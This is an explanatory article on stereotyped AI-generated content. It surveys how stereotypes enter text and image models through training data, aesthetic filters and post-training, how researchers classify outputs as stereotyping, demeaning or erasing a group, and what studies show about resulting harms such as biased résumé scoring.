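# Harms from stereotyped AI-generated content: amplified bias, exclusion, unfair hiring, self-image and distrust

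## Stereotypes in generated content and the harms they can cause

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures and other media. A chatbot writes a reference letter or summarises a job application, and a text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description. Many requests involve people, but few describe them in detail. The prompt "a nurse at work" does not specify the nurse's sex, age or skin colour, but the picture has to show something for each. Researchers have found that the systems often fill such gaps with stereotypes, and that some social groups rarely appear at all. Critics blame this output for harms ranging from lost job offers to lower self-esteem. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others.

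### What counts as a stereotype

A stereotype is a generalised belief about what members of a social group are like. It may be hostile ("women are bad at maths"), flattering ("women are caring") or neutral. Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, divide a stereotype into five parts: the group, the attribute, the link between them, the people who hold the belief, and the context that gives it meaning. Hostile stereotypes about African Americans are common in the United States but much less so in South Asia, so a test written for one place may measure little in the other. A lopsided pattern is not always a stereotype, because it may reflect a fact, and Davani and colleagues give the example that French kings of the 1600s were white.

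In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, Beeghly argues that the definition of "stereotype" should not imply falsehood, as the word does in everyday use. Many stereotypes are too loose for one counterexample to refute. "Women are empathetic", for example, contains no "all" or "most", so a single callous woman does not disprove it. One of her cases is *Nguyen v. INS*, in which the US Supreme Court in 2001 upheld citizenship rules that demanded more of American fathers than of American mothers when a child was born abroad outside marriage. Justice Kennedy reasoned that mothers do have a better chance of forming a close bond with the child, so the rules involved no stereotype. Justice O'Connor replied in dissent that a stereotype "may hold true for many, even most, individuals". A generalisation can be right on average and still do an injustice to a particular person. The son in this case had lived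 in Texas with his father since he was six, and he lost his claim to citizenship.

Flattering stereotypes can also be harmful. The idea that women are polite has a history of expecting women to serve, and Davani and colleagues warn that it could affect which jobs a system recommends to them. People are also less likely to notice bias when a stereotype is flattering. Kay, Day and colleagues (2013), in *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, gave students a made-up newspaper report about scientific research. In one version, Black people scored higher than white people on athletic ability; in the other, they scored lower on intelligence. Of the students who read about athletic ability, 44% said the article contained some bias, compared with 74% of those who read about intelligence.

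In a later experiment by the same team, 142 students read one of these articles or one about the seabed, then rated from 1 to 9 how far nature explains any differences between Black and white people. The average was 6.04 after the athletics article, 4.88 after the intelligence article and 5.05 after the seabed article. The positive stereotype therefore did more than the negative one to strengthen belief in inborn racial difference. The groups were small (roughly 40 to 55 students each) and the experiment concerned a single stereotype, but a repeat with new students gave the same pattern.

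*True and Moral by Repetition*, a psychology paper on flattering stereotypes, suggests that people who avoid saying bad things about a group may compensate by stressing its good qualities. AI developers work hardest at suppressing hostile output, so a chatbot that never insults women could still repeatedly describe them as caring.

### Harm through portrayal and harm through allocation

Research on AI fairness distinguishes two kinds of harm, a distinction that *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) credits to Barocas and colleagues. Representational harm comes from the way a system portrays a group or leaves it out, regardless of what the group's members receive. Allocative harm occurs when someone unfairly withholds a job, loan or other good from members of a group.

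*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) illustrates representational harm with image-search results that present women as "smiling" or "beautiful" and men as "leaders" or "engineers". Such results rank people even though they don't directly deny anyone a job. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an allocative harm, in which language models recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects. An employer who acted on that advice would be denying them work. The two harms can have the same cause, since a model that depicts engineers as men may also give biased advice on whom to hire.

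Allocative harm has had more attention. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate AI ethics, counted 198 measures of allocative harm and 104 of representational harm. Engelmann and Susser offer two reasons. Older AI systems mostly made predictions, such as whether a borrower would default, and allocative harm is easier to measure, since a lender can count the loans it grants to each group more easily than anyone can count portrayals. But chatbots and image generators are made to express things, and a single one can portray any group in any setting, which makes representational harm the more pressing problem.

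They also object to the obvious remedy of making portrayals accurate. Groups have unclear boundaries, their members disagree about what would be accurate, and even a true portrayal can help keep a group in a lower social position. They would rather ask whether a portrayal makes it harder for people to take part in society as equals, which agrees with Beeghly's point about true stereotypes. But that effect is much harder to measure than the gap between a set of pictures and a census, so most research still measures the gap.

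### Where a stereotype can enter a model

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, a program feeds it text, has it predict the next word or word fragment, and adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation more likely. If "nurse" appears with "she" more often than with "he" in the text, the model will learn that association along with the grammar.

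Most of the training text comes from the web. Ziems and colleagues note that a small, active minority of users writes most web content, and that Western, educated and wealthy people are over-represented among them. Developers then filter out text they consider low-quality. A filter that uses Wikipedia as its standard keeps mainly neutral, third-person Standard American English and can discard minority dialects as noise.

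The next stage is post-training, in which people write example answers or choose the better of two responses, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The model also picks up their idea of a professional tone or a sensible answer. In OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected such material from more than 13,000 people, 89% of the annotators identified as male and their median age was 26. Ziems and colleagues also report that post-training can narrow the range of a model's answers until it portrays whole groups in one dimension. This is called flattening, which means portraying the members of a group as more alike than they are.

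Text-to-image models go through similar stages but learn from captioned pictures instead of plain text. The usual training method, diffusion, adds random noise to pictures and teaches the model to remove it, using the caption as a guide. The finished model can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture. The training sets are too large for people to check by eye. *Lens* (2026), which describes one such model, reports about 800 million images after filtering, and *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven successive filtering stages.

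Software makes many of the choices about training data. For *JoyAI-Image* (2026), another model wrote the captions, and an automatic aesthetic scorer discarded pictures below a threshold that rose as training went on. If a captioning model tends to write "nurse" under women in scrubs and "doctor" under men in scrubs, the image model will learn the same pattern. Aesthetic criteria have the most influence near the end of training. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a late stage with only about 650,000 images, each of which had to have strong aesthetic quality, clear composition and a well-defined subject. Whether such rules change who appears in the pictures depends on whose faces, clothes and homes score well, which one cannot tell from the rules alone. Developers can also try to counteract such skews, and the *JoyAI-Image* pipeline includes a step that rebalances the data in favour of rare subjects.

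Stereotypes can also enter when people use a model. The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open with patterns learned in training. Many products also add standing instructions, called a system prompt, to every request, and a line in these can widen or narrow the range of people shown. Finally, the user often chooses among several outputs, and choosing the image that best fits their own idea of what an engineer looks like adds a stereotype from outside the model.

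### Three kinds of study

An audit is a systematic test of a system's outputs across social groups. A researcher might request a thousand pictures of engineers, count the women, and compare the count with a baseline such as census figures or equal shares. The result describes one system on one set of prompts, and its meaning depends on the baseline. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) criticises audits that treat any departure from equal shares as stereotyping, because stereotypes have a direction. A set of pictures in which most doctors are women, for example, departs from equal shares but runs against the familiar stereotype. According to *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), earlier studies each examined one type of bias through one type of task, so a good result on gender in a question-answering test is little evidence of how a system treats caste in a short story.

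A paired test is an audit that changes only a group signal and compares the results. For example, a researcher submits the same CV twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference, which a simple count cannot establish. But a name can also hint at age, class or religion, and the test doesn't measure whether a recruiter would have followed the score.

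Exposure experiments test how AI outputs affect people by showing them the outputs and measuring how their judgements change. The newspaper experiments by Kay and colleagues had the same design but used articles instead of AI output. Researchers randomly assign what each participant sees, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to the material. The setting is unrealistic, however, because participants usually see a handful of items and answer questions in the same session, while the worry about AI concerns years of casual exposure. These experiments also don't measure how often real systems produce the outputs shown.

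*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) distinguishes a system's behaviour, or what it puts out, from harm, which is an effect of that behaviour in the world. An audit measures only the behaviour. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, cite research in which statistical disparities in AI portrayals did not reliably predict how the portrayals shaped people's beliefs. Much depended on who the viewers were and what they already thought. A claim that biased pictures make people more prejudiced therefore needs both an audit to show that the pictures are common and an exposure experiment to show that seeing them increases prejudice.

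### Two causes and five effects

A model can produce biased content by inheriting a skew from its data or by making that skew larger. This bias may lead to exclusion, unfair hiring, changed judgements of other people, damaged self-image, and distrust of AI. An invented firm that makes dialysis machines can show how these effects connect. It employs engineers to design the machines and nurses to teach patients how to use them. It fills its recruitment page with generated pictures of engineers and nurses, and uses a language model to score the applications.

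Bias amplification occurs when a model's output is more skewed than a stated baseline. Suppose that 80% of the engineers in the image model's training pictures are men. If 80% of the engineers it draws are also men, it has inherited the skew, but if 95% are, it has amplified it. The baseline has to be stated because the answer depends on it. If only 60% of the firm's own engineers are men, even the 80% output would be amplified relative to its staff. Measuring amplification properly is harder than subtracting one percentage from another.

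The firm puts a dozen of the pictures on its web page. The engineers are all men of about thirty, none of whom uses a wheelchair, and the nurses are all smiling young women. This is exclusion, which includes erasure, the failure to show a group at all or to show what distinguishes it. When the firm asks for "a diverse team", the model adds a Black colleague who looks much the same in every picture, which is an example of flattening. Deciding exactly when a picture stereotypes, demeans or erases a group requires firmer tests than a glance at a web page.

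Meanwhile the language model gives an engineering application 82 points under the name Daniel and 76 under Danielle. The firm interviews everyone above 80, so Danielle is not interviewed, which is an allocative harm. The pictures did not cause this harm, since they came from a different system, although both systems may have learned the same patterns from the web. Another model, or the same one after more post-training, might favour Danielle.

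The pictures could still affect hiring by changing how people judge others. A manager who sees the page every morning may come to expect engineers to look like the men on it, and may ask a woman an extra question in an interview. An audit of the image model could not detect this.

Visitors to the page may also apply it to themselves. A girl choosing her school subjects, or a man thinking of retraining as a nurse, might conclude that the work is for other people. Fazelpour and Magnani regard this as separate from representational and allocative harms because it narrows the range of futures a person can imagine. They don't treat the effect as automatic, since the same page might leave one girl indifferent and make another determined to prove it wrong.

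Stereotyped content causes distrust only when people notice it. An applicant recognises that the pictures are AI-generated, sees who is missing, and wonders whether the software that will read her CV is biased too. She may decide not to apply, so she loses a chance at the job and the firm loses a candidate. Her suspicion is correct in this case, though, and it would be odd to count a well-founded doubt as a harm. The harm is clearer when people give up on a tool that would have treated them fairly.

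## When an output stereotypes, demeans or erases a group

The pictures on the dialysis firm's web page look wrong at a glance, but two people who notice this may disagree about why. One might object that none of the engineers are women, the other that the nurses do nothing but smile. Since 2017, researchers have tried to define such faults precisely enough to test for them. They still disagree about when a bad output becomes a harm and whether an accurate portrayal can be harmful.

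### How the categories developed

The distinction between allocative and representational harm comes from *The Problem With Bias* (2017), a conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Crawford presented the idea the same year in a keynote at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, one of her examples came from Latanya Sweeney, who reported in 2013 that searches for typically Black names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. These advertisements link Black people with crime even if nobody acts on them. They also contribute to an allocative harm if an employer sees them when looking up an applicant and acts on them.

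Research remained imprecise at first, even with the new vocabulary. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language systems. It found that their motivations were often vague or inconsistent, and asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

Other researchers widened the list of harms. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks in six areas, including harm through norms. For example, a model that uses "family" to mean a father, a mother and a child excludes other families without making any claim about them. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 172 sources and added three themes to the original two: poorer service for some groups, harm between people, and harm to society.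 It also defined harm as an adverse experience that people have once a system is in use, so an output alone does not count as a harm.

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, studied software that labels photographs. They found that it can harm a group's standing in four ways: by stereotyping the group, demeaning it, erasing it, or "reifying" it, which means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. Even correct labels can stereotype, for instance if the software tends to label men by profession and women by appearance. They also noticed that the remedies for these harms conflict. Deleting all gender labels stops the software from guessing gender from hair length, but it also erases gender groups from the descriptions.

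### The speech-act scheme

Many of these lists blur the distinction between a system's behaviour and its effects. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, by Emily Corvi and colleagues at Microsoft Research, bases that distinction on the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "Could you close the window?" utters some words (the locution) and thereby makes a request (the illocutionary act). Whatever happens as a result, such as the listener closing the window or objecting, is a perlocutionary effect.

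A language model has no intentions, so Corvi and colleagues identify the act by how a human reader would understand the output. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts in this sense, and harms are their effects, which can be immediate (first-order) or later (second-order). An output is representationally harmful when its immediate effect is that it "entrenches" a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. Changes in what people believe or feel can be immediate or later effects.

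An output that mentions a hierarchy entrenches it only if it also presents the ranking as right, gives a reason for it, encourages people to act on it, or redraws it, for example by denying that one of the groups exists. "Older applicants often face discrimination" mentions age but does none of these, so it is harmless under the scheme.

The three acts differ in which similarities and differences they convey:

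| Act | What the output conveys | Is the trait a mark of true membership? | Typical forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Members of a group are like each other and unlike other groups | Yes | Describing what a group is like, or prescribing what it should be like |
| Demeaning | A group differs from others in a way that lowers it | No | Insulting a group, treating it as foreign, reducing it to one feature, or comparing it to animals or children |
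| Erasure | The groups in a hierarchy are fewer, or more alike, than they really are | Not part of the definition | Denying that a group exists, or that its needs and experiences differ |

The least familiar part is the "mark of true membership", which makes a trait a test of who belongs. "Scots are thrifty" describes Scots as alike and as different from other people, but it also hints that a Scot who spends freely is not quite a proper Scot. Corvi and colleagues call this authenticity, and it is their only formal dividing line between stereotyping and demeaning. They list 36 patterns under the three acts, and 20 of them are ways of demeaning.

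### Four test sentences

Suppose that the dialysis firm asks a chatbot for text to go with its pictures, and the chatbot produces four doubtful sentences.

The sentence "Women have a natural gift for calming patients" stereotypes a group within the gender hierarchy. It presents women as alike and implies that men lack the gift. The word "natural" makes the gift part of being a woman, so a brusque woman seems to fall short. The sentence is a compliment, but Corvi and colleagues include flattering and neutral stereotypes in their definition. They are less clear about whether flattery counts as stereotyping or demeaning. One of their notes describes glorifying a group as a form of stereotyping, while their list of patterns puts "glorifies" under demeaning.

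The sentence "Older engineers aren't much fun to work with" sets older engineers apart from younger ones and ranks them lower, but it hardly suggests that an amusing 60-year-old is not really old. It therefore counts as demeaning, under a pattern for describing a group as unpopular or unsuccessful. Someone could argue that dullness is part of the popular image of old age, which would make the sentence a stereotype too. The scheme allows both labels, and Corvi and colleagues give both to a sentence that compares women to Ferraris, which the speaker admires but will never be able to get.

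The sentence "Deaf applicants need nothing that other applicants don't" is an example of erasure. It sounds egalitarian and contains nothing bad about deaf people, but it denies that a deaf applicant may need an interpreter at the interview.

A chatbot might write, "Danielle is too soft-hearted to manage engineers." The sentence fits a stereotype about women, but it is about one person and doesn't mention her sex. Corvi and colleagues discuss a similar sentence about someone called Sally who is terrible at maths. They point out that a reader can't be sure Sally is a woman, and that the remark may simply be a fair report of her results. They call the effect a "harm of individual characterization", which they separate from harms to groups. The annotation rules for FairPrism, an earlier collection of 5,000 labelled examples, instead counted such sentences as "somewhat" stereotyping. If the chatbot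 had added "like most women", both schemes would count the sentence as stereotyping.

Corvi and colleagues have the better argument about single sentences, since otherwise any criticism of a woman that matched a stereotype would count as sexist. But suppose the chatbot calls 300 of 1,000 Danielles soft-hearted and only 20 of 1,000 Daniels with the same record. No single sentence would count as stereotyping, yet the system treats the names differently. A paired test would detect this, but Corvi and colleagues' scheme would not, because it classifies outputs one at a time. They acknowledge that they leave out approaches based on distributions. Similarly, the fault in the firm's web page is that all the engineers pictured are men, which no single picture would show.

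The scheme also covers only text, although its makers expect others could adapt it. *Going PLACES* (2026) had people in the Global South test image models with their own prompts, then sorted the failures using a taxonomy made for language. A participant from Karnataka, in southern India, reported that the prompt "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies. The study lists this as regional stereotyping, but it could equally count as erasure of the south, and a picture has no wording to help a reader choose between the two labels.

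### Judging what is missing

Erasure is the hardest of the three to identify because it is often an omission, and every text omits most things. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that nobody can show that an output erases something without describing a better output. They also criticize Corvi and colleagues for limiting erasure to social groups, because a text can also erase a language, a topic or a piece of history.

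Their own definition has six parts, which they illustrate with a program that summarises news. An article reports that police shot a man, and the summary says that he "died in an officer-involved shooting". The *object of analysis* is the summary, and the *target* of the suspected erasure is the role of the police. The *base knowledge* is the information that the output should reflect, in this case the article. If the article had not mentioned who fired, the summary would have erased nothing. A better *alternative* would be "police officers shot and killed him". The *de-emphasis* is in the wording, which hides who fired. The *background conditions* are the social patterns that the output should not repeat, here a tendency in the media to play down police violence.

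On the firm's web page, none of the dozen people uses a wheelchair. Anyone who calls this erasure would have to describe what the page should show instead. It might show one wheelchair user in twelve, or match the share in the population or among the firm's staff. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure in language systems and found that the papers rarely described such an alternative. One of the nine compared how often a model named each country with that country's share of the world's English speakers, but Liu and colleagues could not tell why that was the right baseline.

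### When the harm happens

Under the speech-act scheme, a stereotyping output does harm as soon as a system produces it, because it reinforces a hierarchy. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) instead defines a representational harm as a change in someone's thoughts, feelings or emotions that could lead to physical, psychological, social or other damage. In the paper's example, an algorithm labels a borrower a credit risk but still considers them suitable for a loan. The borrower gets the money, so there is no allocative harm, but they may think less of themselves because of a mistaken label.

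They mainly argue that people reason about what they see and compare it with their own experience, so a definition limited to observable behaviour takes this crucial step for granted. Their approach also explains why praise for a "model minority" can hurt: it may cause stress and lower self-esteem in people who feel they have to live up to it.

Extreme cases cause trouble for both views. If a model writes a stereotyping sentence into a log file that nobody ever opens, the view that harm happens at the moment of production implies that the sentence has done harm, which is hard to believe. This also fits badly with the scheme's own account of meaning, which depends on how a human reader understands the words. Corvi and colleagues seem to need at least one reader for the harm to occur.

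A woman who has been told many times that engineering is not for her might read it again without anything in her mind changing. On a simple reading of Chien and Danks's definition, reading it again did her no harm. A measure based on change would then show the least harm among the people whom stereotypes had already discouraged most. Chien and Danks could reply that the right comparison is with what she would have come to think if the messages had stopped. This saves the definition, but nobody can observe what she would have thought.

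Mental changes are hard to measure even in ordinary cases. Psychologists have questionnaires for stress, social anxiety and self-esteem, but researchers would have to give them before and after people used a chatbot. Some effects might take years or decades to appear, too late to trace them to a particular conversation. Constant surveys would also annoy users and skew the sample towards those willing to answer. Chien and Danks therefore expect that researchers will often have to infer mental changes from behaviour.

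The two sides disagree less than their definitions suggest. Corvi and colleagues count changed beliefs and hurt feelings among the possible effects of an output, and regard Chien and Danks's list of harms as a complement to their own. A developer can reject a stereotyping output before it hurts anyone, just as a food inspector can reject a batch of milk for its bacteria before anyone falls ill. But the inspector's limit is based on studies of people who fell ill. Exposure experiments have to establish a similar link between AI outputs and their effects on people. Without that evidence, "risk" is a better word than "harm" for an output that merely fits a category.

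### Whether accuracy is the right standard

None of the three definitions in the speech-act scheme depends on whether an output is true. Yet the most common complaint about a stereotype is that it is false, and much technical work tries to make portrayals more accurate, for example by training models on surveys of the groups concerned. Engelmann and Susser reject this remedy.

As an example of an accurate portrayal that holds people down, they cite Safiya Noble's 2013 finding that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. This roughly matched the American workforce, but it repeated an association that gives women the lower-status job. They also question who has the authority to judge accuracy. A company can ask members of a group how they want a model to portray them, but it still chooses whom to ask, what they may discuss and whether the answers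 change anything.

The most basic objection is that groups have no fixed identity to portray accurately. Post-training can hide disagreements within a group because it usually combines annotators' judgements into a single score. If half the annotators find a portrayal respectful and half find it insulting, the model learns from an average that represents neither view.

The standard they prefer, equal participation in society, comes from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who calls it "parity of participation". It requires that people have enough money and other resources, and that established cultural norms do not systematically devalue some of them. Such norms can harm a group by exaggerating its difference or by ignoring what is distinctive about it. These two harms correspond closely to stereotyping and erasure. Fraser also tests remedies by this standard, so a religious minority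 may have a good claim to recognition, but not for a practice that subordinates the women within it.

The best argument for accuracy is that outsiders can check it. Anyone with census figures can show that an image model draws too few female engineers, and the developer can't easily dispute the count. The objection about shifting groups is strong for questions like what a typical Tamil wedding looks like, but much weaker for what share of engineers are women.

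Accuracy also matters to people who want to reduce inequality. Someone who asks a chatbot how many surgeons are women needs the real number, because a more encouraging one would hide the problem. Chien and Danks similarly argue that a model that links low education with low creditworthiness may be describing the economy correctly, which could help a government design support. Removing the link might lead lenders to approve people for loans without the support they need. Engelmann and Susser accept part of this case, agreeing that inaccuracy is a useful warning sign and that idealised portrayals might make a system somewhat less reliable and less trusted.

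A census couldn't show whether their own standard had been met. Fraser holds that no metric can calculate parity and that people have to decide through public argument whether it exists. The public can't debate every answer a chatbot gives, so at most it could debate general rules, such as what an image model should show when a prompt doesn't specify a person's sex. Even then, someone would have to show that the model's portrayals lower a group's standing, and separate their influence from that of films, advertising and the job market. Somebody would also have to decide who takes part in the debate, which raises the question of authority again.

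Accuracy is a good enough standard for judging statements of fact. The speech-act scheme counts "nursing is women's work" as a stereotype, but not "most nurses are women", which gives a proportion without implying what a nurse or a woman should be. A single picture, however, can't show a proportion. Suppose nine in ten nurses in some country are women, and an image model matches this share exactly. A thousand of its pictures would be an accurate sample, but nine in ten users who asked for one nurse would still see a woman.

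Drawing nurses as men half the time would give more users an unfamiliar picture and misrepresent the profession. It could also harm the group shown less often. Chien and Danks consider a model that shows computer scientists only as white or Asian men. If a developer added women, some men might become less likely to imagine themselves in the job. Chien and Danks count this as a possible harm but a justifiable one, because the men's extra encouragement came from a biased history and they had no right to it. The same reasoning would not obviously apply to female nurses, whose majority has brought them lower status than doctors. More pictures of male nurses might raise that status, lower it or not affect it at all, and finding out would take evidence about effects, which neither a census nor a philosophical standard provides.

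## How stereotypes pass from training data into outputs

When the dialysis firm asked for pictures of nurses, it got young women, although the prompt mentioned neither sex nor age. Their youth could have had several sources. People may have put more photographs of young women online, filtering may have kept a larger share of those photographs, and the people who rated the model's output may have preferred pictures of young women. Researchers know a good deal about the material online and about what models fill in when a prompt leaves details open. They know less about filtering and ratings, which mostly take place inside companies.

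### How old women and men look online

It is usually hard to show that a stereotype is false. Testing whether men are more logical requires agreement on what counts as logic, and many stereotypes also rank one group above another, which no measurement can confirm. Age is easier to check because a census records workers' ages. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) tested the idea that working women are younger than working men in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*. The idea is false in the United States, where the census has shown no clear difference between the ages of women and men in the workforce since 2009, and occupations with more women do not have younger workers.

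They compared these facts with nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. The largest part of the study used 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from a database of English words. The team collected the top 100 Google images for each category, and three people judged the sex and age band of every face. Women were judged younger than men by 0.37 of an age band on Google and 0.71 on Wikipedia. These gaps don't convert exactly into years, because some bands cover six years and others twenty.

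The age gap also appears in photographs of celebrities, whose dates of birth are public, so it can't be due only to the judges thinking that women looked younger, perhaps because of make-up or lighting. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google's images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. Each photograph of a 27-year-old actress is accurate, but showing her more often than her older colleagues creates a false impression.

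Guilbeault and colleagues also matched 867 of their categories to occupations in the census. They compared ages by industry because they could not get census figures that gave both age and sex for single occupations. In management and sales, Google's images showed men as older than women by a wider margin than in any census year. In production and service work, women were older than men in every census year, but the images showed men as older. The researchers stress that the gap is widest for prestigious and well-paid jobs, but this pattern is weak. The correlations with status, prestige and earnings are between 0.08 and 0.11, so each accounts for about 1% of the variation.

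The skew in text is much more regular. GPT-2 Large, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had no post-training, so its associations come fairly directly from web text. It represents each word as a list of numbers, from which researchers can calculate whether the word lies closer to "female" or "male" and closer to "young" or "old". Across the 3,495 categories, male and older associations had a correlation of 0.87, which means that a word with a more male association nearly always has an older one too. The correlation doesn't measure how many years separate women from men. "Intern" and "secretary" were among the youngest and most female words, while "chairman of the board" was among the oldest and most male. Eight other language models showed similar patterns.

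Web pictures influence people as well as models, and some of those people will write captions or rate answers for later models. In an experiment by the same team, 459 Americans each judged 22 occupations from a set of 54. One group searched Google Images for each occupation, uploaded a picture of someone doing the job, and estimated the average age of people in it. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples, before estimating ages. For the same occupation, people who uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man.

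That figure overstates the pictures' effect. Control participants, who had not looked up any workers, already put the average age 2.15 years lower in jobs they thought of as women's. After adjusting for differences between occupations and between participants, the researchers found that the pictures widened this gap by 0.84 years. Participants also chose which picture to upload, so they were not randomly assigned to see a woman.

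The evidence on hiring is weaker. Control participants recommended older recruits for jobs they associated with men, with a correlation of 0.58 across occupations. They had seen no pictures of workers in the experiment, so this correlation reflects beliefs they already held.

### What an image filter keeps

Developers use aesthetic scorers to filter the images in their training data. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited a widely used scorer, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, to learn whose pictures such filters keep. LAION, a non-profit organisation, had collected 5.86 billion captioned images from the web. About 1.2 billion of those with English captions scored at least 4.5 on the predictor's ten-point scale, and the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular text-to-image model, were trained on this set. About 625,000 of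 these images, or one in 2,000, scored at least 6.5, and researchers often use this smaller set for the last stages of training.

Taylor and colleagues looked for words in the captions that made an image more or less likely to reach 6.5. They used a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(word and kept) / (P(word) × P(kept)) ]

Each P is a share of the images, and "kept" means a score of at least 6.5. If images with a certain word in the caption pass the filter at the same rate as the others, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The logarithm is positive if they pass more often and negative if they pass less often.

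"Woman" and "women" together had the highest pass rate through the filter of all the identity terms. Images whose captions mentioned Christians, Hindus or Buddhists also passed more often than those whose captions mentioned Jews or Muslims. The filter tended to remove images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ people. Of the 625,000 images it kept, 102 had captions with the word "gay", 20 with "lesbian", nine with "transgender" and none with "non-binary".

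The measure can mislead without such counts. The terms for white and for Latino people had the same value, −0.95, but those for white people appeared in 9,617 captions and those for Latino people in only 26. Even the larger count is uncertain, since "white" also describes walls and wedding dresses.

Taylor and colleagues see the filter's tendency to keep more pictures of women as a continuation of the "male gaze", the habit in Western art of painting women for men to look at. They may be right, but the audit counted words in captions, which give little information about how the women look or what they are doing. If the filter is also more likely to keep younger faces, it would widen the age gap that Guilbeault and colleagues found online, though neither study tested this.

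The predictor was trained on ratings from a small and unusual group of people. The largest source was 255,530 photographs from an English-language competition website, whose members scored each other's work between 2002 and 2012. Another 146,372 images came from an early image generator. These were rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87.4% of the ratings. The last 26,730 images came from the web, and 18 volunteers rated them. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and said in a video that he had combined the three sources in the way that best suited his own taste. He also invited others to improve on it.

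In the competition data, photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional. The predictor learned only the average scores, so a high threshold is likely to remove these photographs.

Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored at least 6.5. Sixty of these were Japanese woodblock prints and nearly all the rest were Western paintings and photographs. No African, Islamic or Egyptian work reached the threshold. Cultural preference explains only part of this result, because no Greek or Roman art and nothing from the arms and armour collection reached it either. The predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures, and much of the museum's collection consists of objects.

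The audit shows that the filter changes the mix of pictures, but not how much this changes a model's output, because nobody trained one model with the filter and another without it. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to current image models, since their developers now disclose less about training data.

### What raters miss

Researchers know even less about what raters reward in post-training. Ziems and colleagues point out that a project manager or client, rather than the raters, has often already decided which values count. Companies publish few of the ratings, so most of the evidence comes from testing models after training. In several tests, models that rejected a stereotype when asked about it still acted on it in another task.

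In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and had the models predict adjectives for the speaker. None of the texts mentioned race. The models linked African American English with words such as "lazy", matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, and chose the death penalty for them more often in invented murder cases. When the prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, post-trained models produced much more favourable words. Post-training had improved the answers about race but not the judgements based on dialect, which widened the gap between them. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, from 2023.

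Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), adapted a method that psychologists use on people. For example, they gave a model a man's name, a woman's name and a list of words about careers and home life, and told it to pair each word with one of the names. They tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models paired the words in stereotyped ways, although they did well on standard tests that use direct questions about bias.

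Such a forced choice can make a slight leaning look strong. Suppose a model gives "Daniel" a 51% chance of following the word "salary" and "Danielle" 49%. If it always prints the likelier answer, it will choose "Daniel" every time. The test therefore shows the direction of an association better than its strength.

Post-training could produce such inconsistent results even if the model holds no secret opinion. It makes approved answers more likely for requests like those the raters saw. A question such as "Are women naturally more caring?" closely resembles many of those requests, so the model learns to answer it carefully. A request for a story about a nurse doesn't ask about stereotypes, and a rater has no reason to mark the story down if the nurse is a kind young woman called Maria. The skew appears only when someone compares the nurses in many stories, which raters don't do. The experiments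 are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

### What the model fills in

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 résumés for the same 54 occupations as in their search experiment. For 34,560 of these, the prompt gave the applicant a name. The men's and women's names were equally common and suggested similar ages and ethnic backgrounds. The prompt didn't specify the applicant's age or career history, so ChatGPT filled them in. On average, it made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, with 0.9 years less experience and a graduation date 1.3 years more recent. A similar age gap appeared when ChatGPT chose the names itself.

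Whether ChatGPT exaggerated the stereotype depends on the baseline. Its gap of 1.6 years is larger than the gap in the census, which is roughly zero, but much smaller than the gap among celebrities on IMDb.

The researchers then had ChatGPT score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, with a correlation of 0.27 between age and score. Each extra year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, or 1.2 points over thirty years. Older men scored highest, although young women scored above young men.

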